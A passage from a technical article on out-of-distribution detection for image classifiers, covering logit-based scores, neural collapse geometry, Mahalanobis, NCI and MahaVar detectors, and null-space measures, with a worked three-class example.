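# Out-of-distribution detection from last-layer collapse geometry

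## Out-of-distribution detection and the geometry of the last layer

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs to a trained model that do not come from its training distribution. Inputs that do come from it are called in-distribution (ID). Most research concerns image classifiers, where the usual OOD input is a picture of something whose class was absent from training. One family of detectors uses the vector that a neural network computes just before its final layer. Late in training, the vectors for training inputs tend to cluster around one point per class, with these points spread out evenly, and the vector for an OOD input often falls elsewhere.

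### Why a classifier labels things it has never seen

A classifier with C classes computes C numbers for each input, the logits z_1 to z_C, and outputs the class with the largest. The softmax function turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to one:

p_c = exp(z_c) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_C))

A classifier with no "none of these" output divides all the probability among the known classes for any input. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu et al., 2025) gives the example of a cat-and-dog classifier shown a picture of an airplane. If the airplane has a feature that separates cats from dogs, the network may label it with high confidence, even though it looks nothing like either animal. Training rewarded the network only for separating cats from dogs and did not reward it for learning features that identify an airplane as neither.

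Adding an extra class for everything else mostly helps with inputs that resemble the examples chosen for that class. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, to separate keyboards from porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. The network handled bottles and cans well, since these resemble the extra-class examples, but did badly on hamsters and mice, which are closer to the keyboard and porcupine classes.

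What counts as OOD is partly convention. An input can belong to a new class, which is called semantic shift, or show a familiar class in an unfamiliar form, which is called covariate shift. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark that several later papers follow, counts a blurry dog as in-distribution because "dog" is still the right label, while *NECO* (Ben Ammar, Belkhir and colleagues, 2023) gives a medical image from a different scanner as an example of data outside the training distribution. Work on last-layer geometry mostly concerns new classes, where every label the network can output is wrong.

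### Scores, thresholds and how to read the results

A detector computes a scalar score s(x) for an input x and compares it with a threshold τ. If s(x) ≥ τ, the detector accepts x as ID; otherwise, it flags x as OOD. A higher score means a more familiar input, though some papers reverse the sign so that a higher score means a less familiar one. A post-hoc detector computes s from an existing classifier without retraining it, which is much of its practical appeal.

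Practitioners usually have to set the threshold τ without a sample of the OOD inputs the detector will face. They commonly choose τ on ID data alone so that the detector accepts a high fraction of that data, as *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) does. When that fraction is 95%, the share of OOD inputs that the detector also accepts is called the FPR95. Lower is better, and an uninformative score would have an FPR95 of 95%.

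The other standard measure, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), doesn't depend on a particular threshold. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, explain it as the probability that a randomly drawn ID input has a higher score than a randomly drawn OOD input. Random guessing gives 50%, and a perfect detector reaches 100%. They chose AUROC over accuracy because, when one kind of input is far more common, a detector can reach high accuracy by always guessing that kind.

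AUROC and FPR95 can rank detectors differently. Liu and colleagues compared two scores on a classifier for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, using pictures of textures as the OOD inputs. One score had the better FPR95 (52.79% against 59.28%) but the worse AUROC (85.22% against 88.50%). This can happen because AUROC averages over all thresholds while FPR95 is measured at only one, so a score can do better at that threshold and worse at others.

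An operator can't tell from either number how many alarms will be false. Suppose 10,000 inputs arrive, 100 of them are OOD, and the detector has an FPR95 of 33%, a decent figure for a CIFAR-10 baseline. The detector catches 67 of the OOD inputs, but it also rejects 5% of the 9,900 in-distribution inputs, which is 495, so nearly nine in ten alarms are false.

False positive rates at 95% may not be comparable across papers, because they depend on whether OOD or ID is the positive class. Zhang and colleagues treat OOD as positive, so their rate is the share of ID inputs that the detector rejects when it catches 95% of the OOD ones. The AUROC is the same under either convention.

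### Near-OOD and far-OOD

Out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs are harder to detect the more they resemble the training classes, so benchmarks report near-OOD and far-OOD results separately. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, Zhang and colleagues put CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet in the near-OOD group because both, like CIFAR-10, consist of photographs of specific objects. Their far-OOD group contains handwritten digits (MNIST), house numbers (SVHN), textures and scenes (Places365). They removed 1,203 Tiny ImageNet images whose content overlapped with CIFAR, and which a detector would therefore have been right to accept.

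The benchmark's first version, *OpenOOD* (2022), distinguished near-OOD from far-OOD sets by type of shift. Near-OOD sets differ from the training data only in class, while far-OOD sets also differ visibly in style. A detector may therefore do well on far-OOD sets partly because of the difference in style, so a good result there may be weak evidence that it recognizes new classes.

The 1,000 classes of photographs in ImageNet-1K are so varied that content did not clearly separate near-OOD sets from far-OOD ones. Zhang and colleagues instead sorted the OOD sets for ImageNet by how badly existing detectors did on them, which makes near-OOD harder by construction. On CIFAR-100, where they sorted by content, the near group can be easier. The softmax baseline described below reached an AUROC of 80.27% on the near group and 77.76% on the far group.

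*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) measures how far each OOD dataset is from the training set instead of relying on such judgements. It embeds the datasets with CLIP, a model that places images and text in one space, and clusters the OOD sets into near, mid and far groups. House numbers fall in the mid group for the CIFAR classifiers but in the far group for a Tiny ImageNet classifier, because nearness depends on the training set as well as the test set.

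### Softmax confidence, maximum logit and energy

Almost every new detector has to beat three simple scores that use nothing but the logits. The oldest is softmax confidence, which Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed as a baseline:

s(x) = max_c p_c

A classifier's confidence can be misleading at face value and still help detect out-of-distribution inputs, because detection depends only on how the inputs rank. One classifier for handwritten digits gave random Gaussian noise an average confidence of 91%, but real digits usually scored higher, so the same score separated digits from noise with an AUROC of 90%.

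More fundamentally, softmax confidence reflects uncertainty about which label fits, not whether any label fits. Li and colleagues tested networks on ImageNet photographs to which several labels apply. The networks were unsure about these photographs, and logit-based scores separated them from OOD images with an AUROC of only about 0.6. The opposite error occurred with striped textures, which belong to no ImageNet class. The networks were about as certain about these as about ID images, and detection fell to roughly chance.

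A large set of classes makes such doubt common. When many classes look alike, softmax divides the probability among the lookalikes, and a clear photograph of a familiar object gets a low score. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, proposed to skip the normalisation and use the maximum logit:

s(x) = max_c z_c

On a ResNet-50 trained on 365 scene classes, replacing softmax confidence with the maximum logit lowered average FPR95 from 53.0% to 36.6% and raised AUROC from 76.0% to 85.8%. The average somewhat overstates the benefit, because much of the gain came from computer-generated blobs, where FPR95 fell from 59% to 6%. On real scenes from classes absent from training, FPR95 was 88% with softmax confidence and 89% with the maximum logit.

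The energy score of Liu and colleagues pools all the logits. With their temperature parameter at one, it is

s(x) = −E(x) = log(exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_C))

where E(x) is the energy, lower for familiar inputs. A short calculation connects the three scores: the logarithm of softmax confidence equals the maximum logit minus the energy score. Anything that raises both by the same amount therefore cancels. Add 5 to every logit and softmax confidence stays put, while the maximum logit and the energy score each rise by 5. In one pair of images from their CIFAR-10 classifier, a familiar photograph and a house number had softmax confidences of 1.0 and 0.99 but energy scores of 11.19 and 7.11. Across six OOD sets the change of score cut average FPR95 from 51.04% to 33.01%, with a much smaller gain in AUROC, from 90.90% to 91.88%.

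Energy and maximum logit usually behave alike, and they have to. The energy score always lies between the maximum logit and the maximum logit plus log C, a gap of at most 2.3 for ten classes. The comparison by Zhang and colleagues bears this out (AUROC in per cent, near-OOD / far-OOD):

| Training set and network | Softmax confidence | Maximum logit | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 88.03 / 90.73 | 87.52 / 91.10 | 87.58 / 91.21 |
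| ImageNet-200, ResNet-18 | 83.34 / 90.13 | 82.90 / 91.11 | 82.50 / 90.86 |
| ImageNet-1K, ResNet-50 | 76.02 / 85.23 | 76.46 / 89.57 | 75.89 / 89.47 |

Dropping the softmax improves results by about four points on far-OOD inputs for ImageNet-1K, but on near-OOD inputs the three scores stay within one point of each other in every row. Li and colleagues found an average FPR95 above 60% for scores of this type across 14 ImageNet models, so most OOD inputs went undetected.

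### Features, class means and neural collapse

All of these baselines depend on the input only through its C logits. Each logit is itself a simple function of the feature h, the vector of p numbers that the network passes to its final linear layer:

z_c = w_c · h + b_c

Here w_c is the weight vector of class c and b_c is its bias. The component of h orthogonal to all the weight vectors does not affect the logits, so it cannot affect a score computed from them. Geometric detectors use h directly, scoring its alignment with a class mean, its component outside the span of the class means, or its length.

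The class mean μ_c is the average feature vector of the training examples in class c, and the global mean μ_G is the average of the class means. The within-class covariance Σ_W is the average of (h − μ_c)(h − μ_c)ᵀ over all training examples, where h is an example's feature vector and μ_c is the mean of its class. The between-class covariance Σ_B is the average of (μ_c − μ_G)(μ_c − μ_G)ᵀ over the classes. If the classes are of equal size, Σ_W and Σ_B add up to the total covariance of the features around μ_G.

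Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, tracked these quantities during training. They trained 480 networks in all, from three families of architecture on seven image datasets, and kept going long after the networks fitted the training labels. The features, means and weights converged on one pattern, which they named neural collapse and described by four properties:

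- **NC1, variability collapse.** Σ_W → 0. The features of each class shrink onto their class mean.
- **NC2, convergence to a simplex.** The lengths ‖μ_c − μ_G‖ become equal for all classes, and the cosine between any two centred means μ_c − μ_G and μ_c′ − μ_G tends to −1/(C−1).
- **NC3, self-duality.** Wᵀ/‖W‖ − M/‖M‖ → 0, where W has the weight vectors as rows, M has the centred means as columns, and ‖·‖ is the root of the summed squares of the entries. Each weight vector ends up pointing along its centred class mean.
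- **NC4, nearest class mean.** argmax_c (w_c · h + b_c) → argmin_c ‖h − μ_c‖. The network outputs the class whose mean lies closest.

NC3 and NC4 are less of a surprise than they look. Papyan and colleagues proved that both follow from NC1 and NC2 if the final layer is the optimal linear classifier for the features, in either the least-squares or the maximum-margin sense. The step to NC4 is short. Expand the squared distance from a feature to a class mean:

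‖h − μ_c‖² = ‖h − μ_G‖² − 2(h − μ_G) · (μ_c − μ_G) + ‖μ_c − μ_G‖²

The term ‖h − μ_G‖² is the same for every class, and under NC2 so is ‖μ_c − μ_G‖². Only the inner product varies between classes, so the class with the largest inner product has the nearest mean.

Researchers rarely report Σ_W alone for NC1, because it depends on the scale of the features. They use Tr(Σ_W Σ_B†)/C, where Tr is the trace and † the pseudoinverse. This metric compares the scatter within classes to the separation between them, and it falls towards zero as collapse proceeds.

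### When collapse appears, and how far it goes

Papyan and colleagues call the period after training error reaches zero the terminal phase of training. In practice, they mark its start at 99.9% training accuracy, or 99.6% on ImageNet, because a few wrong labels can make a perfect fit impossible. Collapse continues well into this phase, while the loss keeps falling.

*Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (2024) stresses that collapse is a matter of degree, with signs that appear before the terminal phase and strengthen as training continues. In *Detecting Out-of-distribution through the Lens of Neural Collapse*, Liu and Qin (2023) likewise saw features cluster around the weight vectors early in the training of a CIFAR-10 network. Detectors built on this geometry depend on its early appearance, because ordinary models seldom reach full collapse. The original experiments used balanced classes,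 no data augmentation, no dropout and 300 to 350 passes through the data, and many networks in use meet none of those conditions.

Instead of NC1, the theory in *MahaVar* (Kim and Yoon, 2026) assumes only that each ID feature lies within some radius of its class mean, where the radius is less than half the distance between any two class means. Every ID feature is then closest to its own class mean, but the clusters can still have width.

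The four properties describe the features of training data, but a detector receives new inputs. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 failed to collapse on test data, and describes settings in which stronger collapse on the training set went with worse test performance. The features of in-distribution test inputs therefore also scatter around the class means, and a detector has to distinguish that scatter from the features of out-of-distribution inputs.

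### How much room a simplex needs

The arrangement in NC2 is a simplex equiangular tight frame, or simplex for short: C centred vectors of equal length, every pair at the same angle, as far apart as equal angles allow. The cosine −1/(C−1) comes from a small calculation. Scale the centred means to unit length. They still sum to zero, so the squared length of their sum is zero, and multiplying it out gives

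C + C(C−1) cos θ = 0

which yields cos θ = −1/(C−1). No C vectors can do better on average, since a squared length is never negative. The angle is 120° for three classes, about 96° for ten, and barely over 90° for a thousand. With many classes the centred means are all but perpendicular.

Because the centred class means sum to zero, each is determined by the others, and together they span at most C−1 dimensions. A full simplex spans exactly C−1, so the feature space must have at least that many dimensions to hold one. (The formal definition in Papyan and colleagues requires C, one more than necessary.) Kim and Yoon point out that ViT-B, a widely used vision transformer, therefore cannot form a full simplex on ImageNet-1K, however it is trained. The thousand class means would need 999 dimensions, and ViT-B's features have 768.

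### An example in three dimensions

A toy classifier with three classes and three-dimensional features makes the geometry concrete. Its class means are

- μ_1 = (10, 0, 0)
- μ_2 = (−5, 8.66, 0)
- μ_3 = (−5, −8.66, 0)

where 8.66 is 5√3 after rounding. The classes are of equal size, and the three vectors sum to zero, so the global mean is zero and the means are already centred. Each has length 10: for μ_2 and μ_3 the squared length is 25 + 75 = 100. The inner product of μ_1 with either of the others is −50, and that of μ_2 with μ_3 is 25 − 75 = −50. Every cosine is therefore −50/100 = −1/2, which is −1/(C−1) for C = 3, and the means form a simplex. They span the plane of the first two coordinates, C−1 = 2 dimensions, and the third coordinate measures what lies outside it.

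Five test features go with the example:

| Feature | Coordinates | What the input is |
|---|---|---|
| A | (9, 1, 1) | familiar (ID) |
| B | (1, 1, 3) | far-OOD |
| C | (7, 2, 1) | near-OOD |
| D | (9, 0, 9) | OOD, with a large part outside the plane of the means |
| E | (1, 0, 0) | OOD, with a small norm |

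## Scores that measure alignment with a class mean

If familiar inputs have features close to their class means, the simplest geometric score is the distance from a feature to the nearest mean. The detectors in this section build on that score. Some replace the distance with an angle, and one also uses the distances to all the other means.

### Mahalanobis distance

Euclidean distance treats all directions alike, although features usually scatter more widely in some directions than in others. The Mahalanobis distance allows for this by dividing each deviation by the usual spread in its direction. In squared form, the distance from a feature h to the mean of class c is

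d_c(h) = (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ_W⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

and the detector's score is

s(x) = −min_c d_c(h)

If the features vary independently along each axis, a deviation of 2 along an axis with variance 4 adds 2²/4 = 1 to the squared distance, and the same deviation along an axis with variance 0.25 adds 2²/0.25 = 16. If Σ_W is the identity matrix, d_c is the squared Euclidean distance.

*A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) introduced this detector. It models the features of each class as a Gaussian with its own mean and a covariance shared by all classes. A practical reason for sharing the covariance, given in *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (2022), is that a single class usually has too few examples for a reliable estimate of its own.

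The shared covariance also connects the Gaussian model to the softmax. Under this model, the probability of each class given h contains the factor exp(−hᵀΣ_W⁻¹h/2), which is the same for every class and so cancels, leaving a softmax of linear functions of h, as in the network's final layer. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) traces the idea to linear discriminant analysis, a classical statistical classifier. The cancelled factor shrinks towards zero as h moves far away in any direction. The Mahalanobis score still depends on this factor, so it retains information about how unfamiliar an input is that the softmax discards.

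The 2018 method also changes the input slightly to bring it closer to the nearest class, measures the distance at several layers of the network, and combines the results with a logistic regression. Müller and Hein (2025) write in *Mahalanobis++* that researchers have since moved to using only the features before the final layer. The extra steps may not improve detection. Liu and Qin, who describe the method with input noise and several layers, report an average AUROC of 69.41% on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18. Kim and Yoon used only the last features, with the same architecture and the same six OOD datasets, and got 88.12%. On an ImageNet ResNet-50, both versions did worse than softmax confidence, at 60.38% and 66.54%.

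Under full neural collapse, Σ_W goes to zero and has no inverse, so this score cannot be computed even though the clusters are as tight as possible. Kim and Yoon add 0.001 to every diagonal entry of the covariance before inverting it, to keep the calculation stable. Networks also differ in how well their features fit the Gaussian model. Müller and Hein attribute the score's poor results on some networks to feature norms that vary too much (see the section on architecture and training).

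In the three-dimensional example, with identity covariance, the squared distances to the nearest mean are 3 for A, 14 for C, 81 for E, 82 for D and 91 for B. A threshold between 14 and 81 flags B, D and E but accepts C, the near-OOD input. Flagging C would require a threshold below 14, which might also reject familiar inputs that lie a little further from their mean than A does.

### From distance to angle

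A cosine score compares the direction of a feature with that of a class mean and ignores their lengths. In an early version, *Hyperparameter-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Softmax of Scaled Cosine Similarity* (2019) changed the classifier itself, replacing the logits with scaled cosine similarities. This separated ID from OOD inputs better but slightly reduced classification accuracy, so the paper suggested running two networks, one for detection and an ordinary one for classification.

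A post-hoc version avoids that cost. Class Typical Matching, from *A Cosine Similarity-based Method for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023), takes the cosine between a test feature and a typical ID feature on an existing network. The paper contrasts this with Mahalanobis distance and with KNN, a detector that measures the distance to the k-th nearest training feature, on the grounds that both use Euclidean distance. For KNN the contrast is weaker than it sounds, because KNN first scales its features to unit length. For two unit vectors a and b,

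‖a − b‖² = 2 − 2 cos(a, b)

so the nearest neighbour by distance is also the nearest by angle.

Ignoring length can make a score miss OOD inputs. In the example, the cosines with the nearest mean are about 0.99 for A, 0.30 for B, 0.95 for C, 0.71 for D and exactly 1 for E. E is an OOD input with a very short feature, but that feature points in the same direction as μ_1, so E scores as more familiar than A. The distance score detected E easily.

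### The Neural Collapse Inspired detector

The Neural Collapse Inspired detector (NCI), which Liu and Qin presented at CVPR 2025, subtracts the global mean μ_G from a feature, then measures the angle between the result and the weight vector of the predicted class. The choice of this weight vector as the reference direction is based on neural collapse.

The subtraction matters because NC2 and NC3 describe the centred means μ_c − μ_G, and the angles between the raw means can be quite different. Adding 30 to the third coordinate of every point in the example changes the means to (10, 0, 30), (−5, 8.66, 30) and (−5, −8.66, 30). The distances between them stay the same, but the cosine between each pair rises from −0.5 to 0.85. All three means now point in roughly the same direction, so angles measured from the origin do little to separate the classes. Real networks can have such an offset. Many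 end with a step that sets negative activations to zero, so their features have no negative entries and the global mean cannot be at the origin. Kim and Yoon measured a global mean of length 21.5 in a ResNet-50.

The link to the weight vectors follows from NC1 and NC3 in three steps:

1. Σ_W is an average of terms (h − μ_c)(h − μ_c)ᵀ, none of which can cancel another. If the average goes to zero, as NC1 requires, then h − μ_c → 0 for every training example. After division by the length of the centred mean, (h − μ_G)/‖μ_c − μ_G‖ and (μ_c − μ_G)/‖μ_c − μ_G‖ become equal in the limit.
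2. NC3 makes (μ_c − μ_G)/‖μ_c − μ_G‖ and w_c/‖w_c‖ equal in the limit.
3. By the triangle inequality, (h − μ_G)/‖μ_c − μ_G‖ and w_c/‖w_c‖ are then equal in the limit too.

Multiplying through by ‖μ_c − μ_G‖ gives

h − μ_G → λ w_c, with λ = ‖μ_c − μ_G‖/‖w_c‖

The result covers only training features. Liu and Qin had to test the hypotheses that ID test features follow the same trend and that OOD features follow it less. In the CIFAR-10 network where they saw early clustering, their detector identified house numbers as OOD with an AUROC of 94.44% halfway through training, compared with 91.27% for softmax confidence.

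### The proximity score and its cones

The limit suggests measuring how far h − μ_G lies from λw_c, but that requires an estimate of λ, which may be poor in a network that stopped training early. Liu and Qin therefore use the angle. Their proximity score for the predicted class c is

pScore = w_c · (h − μ_G) / ‖h − μ_G‖

This score equals ‖w_c‖ times the cosine between w_c and h − μ_G, so it ranks inputs with the same predicted class exactly as the cosine does.

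With a threshold τ, the detector accepts a feature if its cosine with w_c is at least τ/‖w_c‖. The accepted features form a cone with its tip at μ_G and its axis along w_c. A longer weight vector gives a wider cone. For τ = 0.8, the angle between the axis and the edge is about 37° if ‖w_c‖ = 1 and about 50° if ‖w_c‖ = 1.25. Classes with longer weight vectors tend to have larger decision regions, so some extra width is reasonable.

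Liu and Qin compared three versions of the score on an ImageNet ResNet-50. Euclidean distance to the scaled weight vector had an average AUROC of 75.2% over five OOD datasets, compared with 83.3% for the plain cosine and 84.4% for pScore. Switching from distance to angle therefore added about eight points, and the adjustment for class added about one more.

The cones have no limit on length, so they accept any feature that points the right way, however close to μ_G it lies. This is the problem with E again. NCI's remedy is to add a multiple of the feature norm, for which Liu and Qin use the L1 norm ‖h‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of the coordinates:

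s(x) = pScore + α‖h‖₁

The section on feature norms explains why OOD features are expected to be short. In the example, suppose each weight vector has length 1 and points along its class mean. With α = 0.01, the scores are 1.10 for A, 1.05 for C, 1.01 for E, 0.89 for D and 0.35 for B, so E drops below A. A much larger α would create a new error. At α = 0.1, D scores higher than A (2.51 against 2.09) because D is long, even though much of its length lies outside the plane of the class means.

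Liu and Qin chose α from four values between 0.0001 and 0.1, using images of random noise in place of real OOD data.

### What NCI achieves

Liu and Qin tested NCI on the OpenOOD benchmark, with six OOD datasets for CIFAR-10 and five for ImageNet. The table gives the average AUROC in per cent, with three other scores for comparison. The SCALE detector rescales each input's features before computing the energy score.

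| Score | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | ImageNet, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 89.83 | 81.55 |
| KNN | 92.18 | 82.55 |
| SCALE | 86.01 | 90.28 |
| NCI without the norm term | 90.47 | 84.41 |
| NCI with the norm term | 90.46 | 88.56 |

NCI's main strength is consistency across benchmarks. KNN beat it on CIFAR-10 and SCALE beat it on ImageNet, but each did worse than NCI on the other benchmark. NCI's mean over the two was 89.51%, the highest in the comparison. On CIFAR-10, its lead over plain softmax confidence was less than one percentage point.

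The norm term made no difference on CIFAR-10 but added about four points on ImageNet. Liu and Qin attribute this to weaker clustering in the ImageNet network, which makes angle alone less effective at separating the inputs. The norm alone averaged only 78.91% on ImageNet. Adding the norm term to KNN raised its ImageNet average from 82.43% to 86.37%, which suggests that the norm provides information that clustering scores generally lack. Replacing the L1 norm with the Euclidean norm lowered the ImageNet average to 85.8%.

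Kim and Yoon later ran NCI themselves and got similar figures. On the ImageNet ResNet-50, they reported 84.54% without the norm filter and 88.17% with it. On CIFAR-10, the average was 90.38% either way, because their validation procedure set α to zero.

NCI also takes little compute. After the network makes its prediction, the score requires only the weight vector of the predicted class and a few operations per feature coordinate. On a Tesla T4 graphics card, NCI took 0.54 milliseconds per image for CIFAR-10 and 6.84 for ImageNet, compared with 0.53 and 6.85 for softmax confidence. KNN, which searches stored training features, took 1.95 and 10.31.

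### MahaVar and the distances to all the means

All the scores so far use only one class, either the nearest or the predicted one. Kim and Yoon looked at the distances to the others. They sorted each input's Mahalanobis distances from smallest to largest and found that ID inputs typically had one small distance followed by a jump to a plateau of large ones. For OOD inputs the jump was smaller. The variance of the distances across classes was therefore usually higher for ID inputs, and their detector, MahaVar, adds it to the Mahalanobis score:

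s(x) = −min_c d_c + α Var_c[d_c]

MahaVar computes these distances after scaling every feature to unit length, a step it takes from Mahalanobis++.

Their theory rests on the relaxed form of NC1 described earlier, which they apply to test inputs as well. Call the radius around each class mean ε and the distance between any two means K, so that ε is less than K/2. The means must also form an exact simplex, but the theory does not need NC3 or NC4. Under these assumptions, and with ordinary squared distances in place of Mahalanobis ones, the variance for an ID input satisfies

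(C−1)K⁴/C² · (1 − γ)² ≤ Var_c[d_c] ≤ (C−1)K⁴/C² · (1 + γ)² + 2ε²K²(C−2)/C

where γ = (ε/K)√(2C/(C−1)). As ε shrinks to zero, both bounds approach (C−1)K⁴/C². In the three-dimensional example K² is 300, so a feature exactly at a class mean has a variance of 20,000. If ε equals A's distance from its mean, √3, the bounds are about 13,700 and 28,100, and A's actual variance is 16,400.

This theorem says nothing about OOD inputs. To compare the two groups, Kim and Yoon have to assume something about where OOD features lie, and their next theorem does so for features that have been centred and scaled to unit length. Let R be the length of the class means in that space, at most 1. If an OOD feature h satisfies

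|h · μ_c| < R(R − ε)/√(C−1) for every class c

then its variance is lower than that of any ID feature.

This condition is hard to meet when there are many classes. With R = 1 and ε close to zero, the limit on the cosine is 1/3 for ten classes but only about 0.03 for a thousand. A random direction in the 2,048-dimensional feature space of a ResNet-50 has a typical cosine of about 0.02 with any one mean, but the largest of a thousand such cosines would be around 0.07. Even random features would therefore nearly always break the condition, and OOD inputs that resemble a training class would break it by more. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so MahaVar may still work when the condition fails. But Kim and Yoon also show that wherever the condition holds, the distance to the nearest mean already ranks the two inputs correctly, so the theorem gives no guarantee in the cases where the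 variance term would be needed.

A corollary drops the condition on OOD inputs and places a stronger one on ID inputs, whose unit-length features must lie entirely within the class-mean span. The ID variance is then at least as high as any OOD variance, with equality only if the OOD feature also lies in the span. Kim and Yoon call the assumption about ID features an idealised limit.

### What the variance measures under an exact simplex

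The role of the span becomes clear from a short derivation. It assumes that the centred class means form an exact simplex with common length R, that the covariance is the identity, and that the global mean is zero. Real networks meet these conditions only approximately. The squared distance to class c is

d_c = ‖h‖² + R² − 2 h · μ_c

Only the last term differs between classes, so the variance of d_c is four times the variance of h · μ_c. The means sum to zero, and so do these inner products, which leaves

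Var_c[d_c] = (4/C) Σ_c (h · μ_c)² = (4/C) hᵀ (Σ_c μ_c μ_cᵀ) h

where Σ_c is a sum over classes. Applying the matrix in brackets to one of the means, μ_k, gives

R² μ_k − R²/(C−1) · Σ_{c≠k} μ_c = R² μ_k + R²/(C−1) · μ_k = R² C/(C−1) · μ_k

because the other means add up to −μ_k. So the matrix multiplies everything in the class-mean span by R²C/(C−1), and it sends anything orthogonal to the span to zero. It is therefore R²C/(C−1) times the projection P, and the result is

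Var_c[d_c] = 4R²‖Ph‖²/(C−1)

Kim and Yoon prove this identity for unit-length features in their appendix. The same argument works for other lengths, because ‖h‖² is constant across classes.

In the example, R is 10 and C is 3, so the variance is 200 times the squared length of the feature within the plane. For A, this gives 200 × 82 = 16,400. The table also lists the share of each feature's squared length that lies in the plane, ‖Ph‖²/‖h‖².

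| Feature | Cosine with nearest mean | Squared distance to nearest mean | Variance of squared distances | Share inside the span |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (ID) | 0.99 | 3 | 16,400 | 0.99 |
| B (far-OOD) | 0.30 | 91 | 400 | 0.18 |
| C (near-OOD) | 0.95 | 14 | 10,600 | 0.98 |
| D (large part outside) | 0.71 | 82 | 16,200 | 0.50 |
| E (small norm) | 1.00 | 81 | 200 | 1.00 |

Without scaling, the variance barely detects D, because D is long enough to have nearly as much length in the plane as A. After the features are scaled to unit length, ranking them by variance gives the same order as the last column. This makes D easy to detect, since its share is only a half, but it moves E from the bottom of the ranking to the top. C is still hard to tell from A because almost all of its feature lies in the plane.

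The identity also shows that, in this ideal case, the variance does not directly measure how close a feature is to its nearest mean. The feature (5, 8.66, 0) lies exactly midway in angle between μ_1 and μ_2, and its squared distances to the three means are 100, 100 and 400. For a feature at μ_1, they are 0, 300 and 300. Both sets have a variance of 20,000, although the first feature is as ambiguous as possible between two classes and the second is a perfect example of class 1.

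Variance alone is therefore a poor detector. On ImageNet, its AUROC averaged only 59.91% over three networks, a ResNet-50 and the transformers Swin-B and ViT-B. Kim and Yoon give much the same explanation, that an input can be far from every class and still have a feature that aligns well with the span. The variance can add information to the distance about the part of a feature outside the span, but this helps only if ID features have a larger share inside the span than OOD features do. Kim and Yoon found that this held on average in all 22 combinations of network and dataset where the feature dimension was at least the number of classes. NECO, described in the next section, uses a closely related ratio directly.

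### MahaVar's results

Kim and Yoon compared MahaVar with Mahalanobis distance, with and without scaling the features to unit length. The figures are average AUROC in per cent, from their own runs.

| Score | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet, three networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 88.12 | 66.85 | 80.24 |
| Mahalanobis, unit-length features | 90.80 | 82.75 | 87.75 |
| MahaVar | 91.12 | 83.80 | 88.64 |
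| NCI with the norm term | 90.38 | 81.38 | 85.17 |
| KNN | 91.81 | 78.35 | 83.36 |

MahaVar had the best average of the methods tested on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, but KNN beat it on CIFAR-10. Most of MahaVar's advantage over the original Mahalanobis score came from the scaling. The variance term added another 0.3 to 1.1 points and lowered the average FPR95 on ImageNet from 47.42% to 44.74%. On the ResNet-50 alone, MahaVar (88.24%) was about level with NCI (88.17%) and below SCALE (90.42%).

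The gain varied with the network roughly as the theory would suggest. It was about 1.2 points for ResNet-50 and Swin-B, whose features have 2,048 and 1,024 dimensions, and 0.3 points for ViT-B, whose 768 dimensions are too few for a full simplex. For the CIFAR-10 network, the variance term raised the average AUROC but lowered it on house numbers from 90.24% to 85.18%.

Computing the variance over only a few classes did not help. When Kim and Yoon used the 100 nearest classes or fewer on the ResNet-50, their validation procedure set α to zero, which removed the term. The gap between the two smallest distances did not help either. Both results are consistent with the identity, in which the variance measures the share inside the span only when it is computed over every class.

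The gains may be overstated because Kim and Yoon chose α using a sample of OOD images, which for ImageNet came from OpenImage-O, one of the five test datasets. They acknowledge that such a sample is rarely available in deployment. But a variant without α, which divides the variance by the distance to the nearest mean, did about as well on the ResNet-50, with an AUROC of 88.40%, so the benefit may not depend on that tuning.

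The other reason is that the published detector doesn't match its theory. The theorems about OOD inputs assume that the global mean is subtracted before features are scaled to unit length, but the detector omits this step. Centring made almost no difference on the two transformers. On the ResNet-50, it lowered MahaVar's AUROC from 88.24% to 85.31%, and from 87.05% to 78.70% when the variance term was left out. Kim and Yoon suspect that the cause is the ResNet-50's non-negative features and large global mean, but they leave the explanation to future work. NCI subtracts the mean on the same architecture and still performs well, so centring may be harmful only when combined with a Mahalanobis distance on scaled features.

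## Scores that measure what lies outside the span of the class means

In the ideal case, the variance score of Kim and Yoon depends on how much of a feature lies in the span of the class means. Several detectors measure this directly, or measure the part outside the span, without computing a distance to any class. They assume that the features of in-distribution inputs lie close to some low-dimensional subspace and that those of OOD inputs lie farther from it.

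### The part of a feature that the classifier ignores

The logits are z = Wh + b, where W has one row per class. Any feature splits into two perpendicular parts:

h = h_W + h_⊥

A feature vector h can be split into h_W, which lies in the span of the weight vectors, and h_⊥, which is perpendicular to all of them and so has no effect on the logits. A ResNet-50 classifier for ImageNet-1K has 2,048 feature coordinates and 1,000 weight vectors, so h_⊥ can vary in at least 1,048 dimensions. Under NC3, h_⊥ is also the part of h outside the span of the class means.

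Cook, Zare and Gader (2020), in *Outlier Detection through Null Space Analysis of Neural Networks*, illustrated the danger with a photograph. They added noise that the network's weights send to zero, and the network could not tell the corrupted picture from the original. Their own measure, NuSA, is the share of a feature's length that the weights can pick up:

NuSA(x) = ‖h_W‖ / ‖h‖

This is the cosine of the angle between the feature and the span of the weight vectors. It equals 1 if the whole feature affects the logits and 0 if none of it does.

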